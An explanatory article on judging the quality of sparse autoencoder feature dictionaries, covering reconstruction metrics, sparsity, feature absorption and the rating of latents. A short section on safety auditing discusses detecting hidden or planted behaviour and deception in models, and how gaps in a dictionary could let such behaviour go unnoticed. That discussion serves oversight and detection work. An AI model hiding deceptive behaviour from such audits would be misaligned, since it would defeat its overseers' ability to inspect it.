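# How to judge competing claims about the quality of learned feature dictionaries

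## What a feature dictionary is and why its quality is disputed

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions learned from the internal activity of a neural network, usually a language model, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept the network uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, use these dictionaries to read what a model represents at a given moment, and sometimes to change what it does. The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds the model's activity from a few active units. Since 2023 researchers have proposed many SAE designs and claimed that most of them improve on earlier ones, but they still disagree about how to test those claims.

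### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, which holds what the model has computed about the text so far. Most of these numbers, or neurons, track more than one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

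One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under this hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is active, concepts with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the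 time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

In symbols, the hypothesis is that an activation vector x is a sum

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₘgₘ

where the g's are the directions of the model's features, m is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all of the a's are zero for any one token. Nobody knows the g's in advance. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, stated the original aim of the method: for every true direction g, the learned dictionary should contain a direction close to it.

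### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f, whose entries are the latents:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of d's is the feature dictionary; c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

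loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, or L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of latents active per token, low, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so they penalize the sum of the activations instead. They also hold every d at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the f's and lengthening the d's to match.

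For example, suppose a dictionary has three latents for two-dimensional activations, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, c = 0 and λ = 0.1. The dot products of the activation vector x = (3, 4) with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. If the encoder's offsets are −4, −4 and 0, adding them gives −1, 0 and 5, and ReLU leaves f = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs x perfectly, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the offsets are 0, 0 and −5, then f = (3, 4, 0). The reconstruction is still perfect, but two latents are active and the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

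Training would therefore favour the one-latent solution. But if the model stores "red" along d₁ and "triangle" along d₂ and uses them separately, the solution with the higher loss is correct, because the one-latent solution includes a "red triangle" unit that the model doesn't have. This distortion, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls feature composition, can't be detected from the loss.

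Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of the rival designs differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- The ReLU SAE is the design above. Its L1 penalty also drags down latents that ought to be active, an effect known as shrinkage. With λ = 1, a lone latent that should output 1 outputs ½, in an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.
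- The Gated SAE, from the same paper, separates the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire, and penalises only the choice.
- The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, with no L1 penalty.
- The BatchTopK SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others.
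- The JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold and sets it to zero below that. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it on L0 directly, with the help of an approximate slope.
- The Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors of nested subsets of its latents. The earliest latents have to rebuild x without help from the later ones, which favours general concepts among them.

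Transcoders and crosscoders are similar to SAEs but reconstruct different things. A transcoder predicts the output of one model component from its input, so its latents describe a step of computation, unlike an SAE's latents, which describe activations at one point. A crosscoder takes activations from several layers, or from two different models, and learns a single set of latents, each with a separate decoder direction for every source. Researchers can use it to study whether a concept persists across layers, or whether further training has added or removed it.

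### Splitting and absorption

Two complications come up in nearly every dispute about dictionary quality. The first is feature splitting, in which a concept that had one latent gets several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64 text, and their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode readable text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognize at first. Their dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

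Whether splitting makes a larger dictionary better or worse depends on what one thinks the true features are. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of very specific features exists and that a small dictionary gives only a coarse summary of it, in which case splitting is progress. Alternatively, the narrow latents may be combinations of a smaller number of basic features, produced by the sparsity penalty. Bussmann and colleagues lean toward this view in the Matryoshka paper, citing work by Leask and others in which only a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the size represented new concepts.

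The other complication is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified it in *A is for Absorption*, using the task of naming a word's first letter because the right answers are clear. As a standard of comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that learns from labeled activations, on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then looked for the latent whose direction best matched each probe.

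In one dictionary, a latent appeared to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most of them and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and reaches 1 for a perfect classifier. But it did not fire on the word "short". A separate latent dedicated to "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the S probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it delivered a similar amount of "starts with S" information to the rest of the model. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe beforehand, switching it off had no significant effect.

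Splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. In another dictionary, the same researchers found one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lower-case l, and a user who finds both has lost nothing. With absorption, the general latent fails to fire on some words it should cover, and the examples on which it does fire don't reveal the omission. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested and traced it to the sparsity penalty, which is lower when one latent fires instead of two.

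### No answer key

No list of a language model's true features exists, so a feature dictionary can't be checked the way an image classifier can be checked against labelled pictures. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular, and advised against settling on any definition too early. Under the second definition, a dictionary would be rated lower for including a real chemical regularity that no chemist has yet noticed.

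Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, comparable to test error in ordinary machine learning, but reported that they had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They relied instead on inspection by eye, reconstruction error, counts of how often latents fired, and toy models with known features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAEBench* that, without true labels, researchers train and compare SAEs on proxy metrics, scores that stand in for a quality they cannot measure. Each proxy metric captures something about quality, but it is misleading to report a gain on one of them as a gain in quality itself.

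### Three meanings of "better"

Researchers who call their dictionary better may mean that it reconstructs the original activations more accurately at the same L0. This is the easiest claim to check, since it needs only the model and some text.

They may instead mean that its latents are closer to the concepts the model uses. This is a much stronger claim, because a latent can track a concept without being part of the model's own computation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats these as separate questions with separate tests. Even a successful experiment can mislead. The survey describes a case from Makelov and others in which editing a direction changed a model's answer as predicted, but through a route the model had not been using before the edit.

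Or they may mean that the dictionary helps someone do a job, such as classifying text or finding the cause of a fault. Usefulness depends on the job. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of latents that encode a text's language. An engineer needs them to make a model answer in French, but removing them improves a search engine that works across languages. Usefulness also depends on the alternatives, since a dictionary that does a job well adds little if a linear probe does it better for less money.

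The Matryoshka SAE shows that a dictionary can be better in one of these senses and worse in another. Bussmann and colleagues compared it with other designs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. It left slightly more of the activations unexplained than the other designs did, but it showed much less absorption and did better when the researchers used its latents to detect or erase chosen concepts. A reader who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected the design that Bussmann and colleagues recommend for practical work. The absorption score is itself a proxy metric based on first letters, and a dictionary that handles first letters well may still mishandle subtler concepts. But the score measures a defect that reconstruction error cannot detect.

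A feature dictionary can be useful even if its features don't closely match the model's own concepts. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues remark that a faithful, sparse and readable description of activations would be worth having even if the superposition hypothesis were partly wrong. But someone who wants to explain the model's reasoning needs features that closely match its concepts.

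### What a safety auditor needs

A safety auditor examines a model for hidden or harmful behaviour, often without knowing what form it would take. An auditor who suspects a specific behaviour can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe, and Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe whenever the target is known. They see a stronger case for an SAE when its reusable vocabulary of latents makes discovery possible. The base64 latents are a mild example, because nobody at Anthropic had set out to learn whether a model distinguishes encoded text from other encoded data. An auditor would hope for similarly unexpected findings about hidden or harmful behaviour.

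An auditor can use a dictionary to find a concept only if the dictionary has a latent for that concept and the auditor comes across it. Reading through 16 million latents at one a minute, day and night, would take about thirty years. Good descriptions and good ways of ranking latents therefore matter as much as the directions themselves. Auditing trials, in which investigators search for a behaviour that someone planted in a model, test the dictionary, the descriptions and the ranking together.

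The auditor also needs the dictionary to miss little, because a miss leaves no trace, whereas a false alarm just takes some time to read. Chanin and colleagues single out deception and bias as cases where unnoticed gaps would do the most harm. If a latent for deceptive statements failed to fire on the ones about money because a narrower latent fired instead, its strongest examples would all still look right, and the auditor would have no reason to doubt it. Rare concepts are also easy to miss. A concept that appears on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so a dictionary can leave it out and still reconstruct well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data in which some features were common and others rare, and the SAEs recovered mainly the common ones. A planted or accidental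 flaw that appears only under unusual conditions would correspond to a rare feature.

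## Reconstruction error and sparsity

Most papers that introduce an SAE design support it by reporting how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations and how many latents it needs to do so. Both measures come from the training objective, so researchers can compute them without deciding what the model's features are. Karvonen and colleagues note that the trade-off between the two has dominated SAE development, while interpretability results often remain inconclusive or secondary.

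### How researchers measure reconstruction

The simplest measure is mean squared error (MSE), the average over many tokens of the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². An MSE of 2 means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others. Researchers therefore divide it by the error they would make by always guessing the average activation vector, x̄. This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and subtracting it from 1 gives the explained variance:

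explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Papers calculate "explained variance" differently. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, uses the formula above. *Llama Scope* (2024), a release of dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, divides the MSE by the squared length of x instead of the variance. Suppose the average activation vector has a squared length of 100, the activations vary around it with a variance of 4, and the MSE is 2. The first formula gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, and the second gives 1 − 2/104 ≈ 0.98.

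Both formulas treat all errors of the same size alike, although a model may be sensitive to some errors and indifferent to others. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and record how much worse it predicts the next token. The increase in the model's prediction loss is the delta loss. A related score, loss recovered, puts the result on a scale:

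loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. Suppose these losses are 2.3, 2.5 and 12. Loss recovered is then (2.5 − 12)/(2.3 − 12) = 0.98. But zeros damage a model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well. Replacing the activation with its average does less damage. If that gives a loss of 6, the same dictionary scores (2.5 − 6)/(2.3 − 6) = 0.95, and the unrecovered share more than doubles.

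Gao and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024 with their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, which recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. They proposed measuring instead how much compute it takes to train a language model that predicts equally well. With the same dictionary's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

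Loss recovered can also exceed 1. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that reconstructions from a dictionary with 64 active latents lowered the model's loss by 0.20, for a score of 1.03. A perfect copy would score 1, so this dictionary must have altered the activations in a way that helps prediction. That change is an error if the dictionary is meant to describe the original model.

The measures don't always agree. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's release of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, reports roughly comparable FVU across sites but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, than for the outputs of single components. Its proposed explanation is that a small error in the running total can do a lot of harm, while a model can tolerate a larger error in one component's output. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering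 Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, where dictionaries for attention outputs tended to recover the model's performance least well. They also found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally improved the delta loss.

### The sparsity–fidelity frontier

A dictionary that uses more latents per token (a higher L0) can reconstruct more, so reconstruction and L0 need to be judged together. If one dictionary explains 80% of the variance at an L0 of 50 and another explains 85% at an L0 of 100, either design could be better. To compare the designs at the same L0, researchers fix the number of latents, train each design several times with different sparsity settings, and plot reconstruction against L0. The curve through a design's best results is its sparsity–fidelity frontier.

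One can compare two frontiers vertically, to see which design reconstructs better at the same L0, or horizontally, to see which needs fewer active latents for the same reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared horizontally when they reported that Gated SAEs need half as many active latents as the older design. If the frontiers cross, the better design depends on the L0 the user wants.

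The comparison also depends on what the researchers hold equal. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the older design 50% more latents. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing errors across dictionaries of different widths, because a wider dictionary has more directions and so reaches a low error more easily. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training every design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, since many other scores also vary with sparsity and comparing only one pair of dictionaries could mislead.

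### The case for these measures

Reconstruction measures take little compute, need no labelled examples, and are unusually good at distinguishing similar dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, training each variant three times. He then checked whether the differences between variants stood out from the differences between runs on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics passed, four of which were the core reconstruction metrics. MSE separated the dictionaries most cleanly.

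This shows that MSE is precise, but not that it measures the right thing. As Chanin points out, any arbitrary but repeatable calculation on the latents would pass a repeatability test.

A better argument for measuring reconstruction is that a dictionary can't reveal information it has discarded. If the model's predictions get much worse when reconstructions replace its activations, the dictionary has lost something the model uses, and careful labelling can't recover it. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

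Reconstruction also improves predictably with size. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries, where L is the MSE divided by the error of guessing the average, n is the number of latents and k is the number active per token:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a dictionary of one million latents and 0.30 for one of 16 million. The second term doesn't contain n, so at this k the error would never fall below about 0.20, however large the dictionary. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse dictionary can't capture. The formula holds only while k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

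In the same experiments, larger dictionaries generally did better on other tests, including a search for latents matching 61 known concepts. But size may have improved both reconstruction and the latents, so these results don't show that a better reconstruction score predicts better latents among dictionaries of the same size.

### What the averages hide

Explained variance gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error into two parts:

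FVU = w × (FVU along the dominant direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions)

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. If w is 0.99, a dictionary that reconstructs this direction perfectly and loses half of everything else has an FVU of 0.005, and its explained variance is 99.5%.

Real dictionaries come close to this. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Leaving out the first token of each text nearly removes the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%. The effect is milder in Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, where the FVU outside the dominant direction is about twice the total FVU.

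Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error in the remaining directions by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and by less than 5% for the other models they tested. Reporting the error outside the dominant direction is a simpler precaution that works for existing dictionaries.

Two dictionaries can also lose different information and still get the same scores. Suppose a model stores a text's language in one coordinate and its sentiment in another. If one dictionary blurs the language and another blurs the sentiment by the same amount, they have the same MSE and may have the same L0, but only the first is useful for studying sentiment. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that such pairs exist, even in two dimensions.

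### Perfect scores without an explanation

Low error and low L0 together don't guarantee that a dictionary explains the activations. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both give the counterexample of an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1. With a latent for every direction an activation vector can take, it can reconstruct each vector perfectly using only one. But it works like a lookup table, so two sentences about the same subject would activate unrelated latents, and a researcher would learn nothing about what the sentences have in common.

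Sparsity can push a finite dictionary in a similar direction to an infinite one, towards narrow combinations of concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports such combinations in larger SAEs.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Feature absorption also improves the sparsity figure. Suppose a model adds an "animal" direction to its activations for every animal, and also a "pig" direction for pigs. The most readable dictionary has one latent for each direction. Both latents fire on the word "pig", and only the "animal" latent fires on "cow". Over 20 mentions of pigs and 80 of other animals, the latents fire 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120 times.

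Suppose instead that the "pig" latent's direction is the sum of "animal" and "pig", and that the "animal" latent does not activate on pigs. The reconstruction is identical, but each word activates only one latent, so the total falls to 100. The older L1 penalty also falls. If the original "animal" and "pig" directions have length one and are at right angles, the activations on "pig" add up to 2 in the first dictionary and √2, or about 1.4, in the second. The second dictionary scores better on both measures, even though its "animal" latent misses every pig.

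Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature fire only when another did, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still learned the other two correctly. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation. Changing size or sparsity did not remove absorption from the dictionaries they examined in real language models.

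### When L0 is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a model has a correct L0, the number of features that are really active on an average token, and that an SAE forced below it will learn the wrong features. Comparing SAEs on a frontier plot, by contrast, assumes that any reasonably low L0 is as good as another.

This happens because features tend to occur together. Suppose feature A is present 80% of the time when feature B is, both have strength 1, and the dictionary can use only one latent. A latent for B alone misses A whenever A is present, so its average squared error is 0.8. A latent that adds 0.8 of A's direction to B's has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The mixture has a much lower error but corresponds to neither feature. Dictionaries also mix features that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. Chanin and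 Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

In a test on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. Another SAE, trained with an L0 of 5, had an MSE of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features, also limited to five at a time, had an MSE of 4.88. Anyone choosing between these two on a frontier plot would have rejected the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

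Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing by measuring the average overlap between latents' directions. In the toy model, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Dictionaries with an L0 near 200 also did best at k-sparse probing, which classifies a concept using only the k most relevant latents. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100. If the correct L0 is about 200, even the range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparisons is almost entirely too low, and mixing lowers the error there.

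The evidence for an L0 of 200 is weaker than the evidence that mixing occurs. Some of the overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one. In earlier work on absorption, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best value varied by letter, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent.

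*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes L0 as typically a design choice that balances readability against reconstruction, rather than something to discover. This view is reasonable for someone who only wants a compact summary of the activations. It's harder to defend for someone who claims to have found the model's own features, because the toy experiment shows that a better summary can contain worse features.

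### Description length as an alternative

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing L0 with description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the active latents. For each active latent, the sender must specify which one it is and how strongly it fires. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the total is at most about

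L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Under this formula, a wider dictionary needs more bits to identify each active latent. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly would take 5,376 bits. A lookup table with one latent for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1 and takes about 2,006 bits by the same formula. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, the result of multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.) With either figure for the lookup table, the GPT-2 dictionary has the shortest description, but it's the only one of the three that loses information.

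Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs that had the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest ones learned latents that looked like whole digits from the training images, and the densest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could be reused in several digits.

Using description length as a measure can also discourage needless splitting. Suppose two independent features are each present half the time. Two latents, one per feature, give an L0 of 1. Three latents, for "only A", "only B" and "both", lower it to 0.75, so the split looks better by that measure. But reporting whether each latent is on takes 2 bits with two latents and about 2.4 with three. If the features nearly always occurred together, the three-latent description would be shorter, and a separate latent for "both" would arguably be justified.

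Absorption is more difficult. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature fires 25% of the time and the specific one 5%. Reporting the two latents separately takes 1.10 bits with the correct dictionary and 1.01 bits with absorption, so absorption still gives the shorter description. If the sender reports the specific latent only when the general one is on, the correct dictionary takes 0.99 bits and becomes the shorter of the two. This agrees with Ayonrinde and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs arranged as trees of general and specific latents could give shorter descriptions, but changing the metric isn't enough for an ordinary SAE.

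Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description length is a fair way to compare dictionaries only when their reconstruction errors are nearly equal. At a fixed width, the error changes with L0, so description length can't be used to choose L0.

### Whether better reconstruction brings better latents

Reconstruction seems to be a poor guide to a dictionary's overall quality, because improving it doesn't reliably improve other results. Researchers who tested SAE-based classifiers on 113 datasets in 2025 noted that newer designs reconstruct better at a given sparsity but don't seem to make better probes. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), the new SAE reconstructed better than the one it started from, but their average probing accuracies were 93.71% and 93.69%, a difference well within the noise. The Matryoshka SAE does better than competing designs on several benchmarks despite slightly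 worse reconstruction. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that explained 71% of the variance while missing most of the true features.

Most of these comparisons involve dictionaries that already reconstruct fairly well, so they don't show that a dictionary with very poor reconstruction would work just as well. A probing test on which both dictionaries score nearly 94% may also be too easy to reveal a small improvement. Reconstruction is therefore more useful for rejecting a dictionary that has lost too much than for choosing between two that have lost about the same amount.

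## Human and automated ratings of single latents

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if nobody can say what its latents represent. Researchers therefore also check whether some concept explains where each latent fires. They first did this by hand. Most papers now report an autointerp score, which measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict where it fires.

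### Ratings by hand

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote a scoring rubric for human raters because they trusted no metric more than human judgment. The rater interpreted a latent by looking at texts on which it fired and at the tokens it made the model more likely to predict next. The rater then gave the latent up to 14 points, with up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the strongly firing tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the predicted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. If some predicted tokens didn't fit, the latent could regain one point when those that did fit had clearly larger effects.

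One author scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The team had divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals to be scored separately, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things look consistent if a rater sees only their strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron. A gap that wide is convincing even with a single rater, though the team had excluded 460 of the dictionary's 4,096 latents because they never or almost never fired.

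Differences between SAE designs are much smaller. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated SAE paper, reports a study in which 5 raters judged 150 latents from the model Pythia-2.8B and 7 raters judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters were authors or colleagues with experience of the task. They rated the latents in random order, without being told which design each came from. For each latent, they saw its strongest examples on a dashboard and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether it was interpretable.

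With No counted as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than latents of the older ReLU design. Moving about one latent in eight up by one answer would produce the same difference. The 90% confidence interval (95% according to a caption in the paper) ran from 0 to 0.26, and a significance test gave p = 0.06. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable.

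For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five raters each judge one latent from each of 81 SAEs, which covered the JumpReLU, Gated and TopK designs at an L0 near 20, 75 and 150. The raters saw examples from the whole range of activation. The three designs received similar ratings, but only 135 each. If about half the latents in every design were interpretable, a gap of up to 12 percentage points between two designs could arise by chance. These studies found no clear difference between the designs, but they were too small to show that the designs are equally good.

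### Tasks with a right answer

Later studies mostly replaced the rater's opinion with a task that has a right answer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave raters five short texts, four of which activated a latent, and asked them to find the intruder that didn't. The task doesn't use a description of the latent, so a badly worded description can't lower the score. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest activations, they reached 78%. One latent in seven scored below 30%, close to guessing.

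Other studies test the description along with the latent. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method of writing descriptions, three annotators used each description to decide which of two similar texts made the latent fire. With descriptions from the best method, they were right on an average of 43.67 of 50 latents, compared with 25 for guessing. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts predicted whether latents from a medical search model would fire on passages, and their pooled predictions were right on 27 of 30. However, the researchers drew those latents from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result doesn't represent typical latents.

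Several groups have also checked whether language models can stand in for human judges. Paulo and Belrose found a rank correlation of 0.85 between their own intruder scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the humans mostly found latents easier to interpret than the model did. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators repeated the automated procedure on 30 latents. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers who hadn't seen the automated scores agreed with the automated pass-or-fail verdicts on 38 and 37 of 40 latents. These results support using a model as the judge, but agreement with humans doesn't show that the test itself is good.

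### How automated rating works

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated rating in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a cheaper version for SAE latents:

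1. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. They show a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and it writes a short description.
3. They give the description to a second language model, the judge, which predicts where the latent fires in other passages without seeing the true activations.
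4. They compare the predictions with the truth.

The judge's task in step 3 depends on the method. In simulation, Bills and colleagues' method, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. In detection, the judge only decides whether a passage makes the latent fire. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with it, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

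Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions matched the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so automated scores predict human ratings fairly well but far from perfectly.

The passages in step 3 should be ones that the judge has not seen and that were not used to write the description. Bricken and colleagues were careful about this, but in the JumpReLU paper Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Google's Gemini Flash predict activations on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions. Their scores therefore measure how well a description summarizes its own examples, which is easier than predicting new ones. They tested 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and found a small improvement from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs, with a wide spread within each design. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van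 der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that choices within the rating procedure affect scores more than the SAE's design does, so small gaps like this are hard to interpret.

### One latent in numbers

Suppose a latent fires on 250 of 100,000 texts. Of these, 200 are about a river in flood, and the other 50 are about burst pipes and activate it only weakly. The language model receives mostly flood texts and writes the description "mentions of rivers". Of the 100,000 texts, 1,000 mention rivers, including the 200 about floods, and the judge applies the description without mistakes.

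The description picks out 200 of the 250 texts on which the latent fires, a recall of 80%. The latent fires on only 200 of the 1,000 texts the description picks out, a precision of 20%, so by this standard the description is far too broad.

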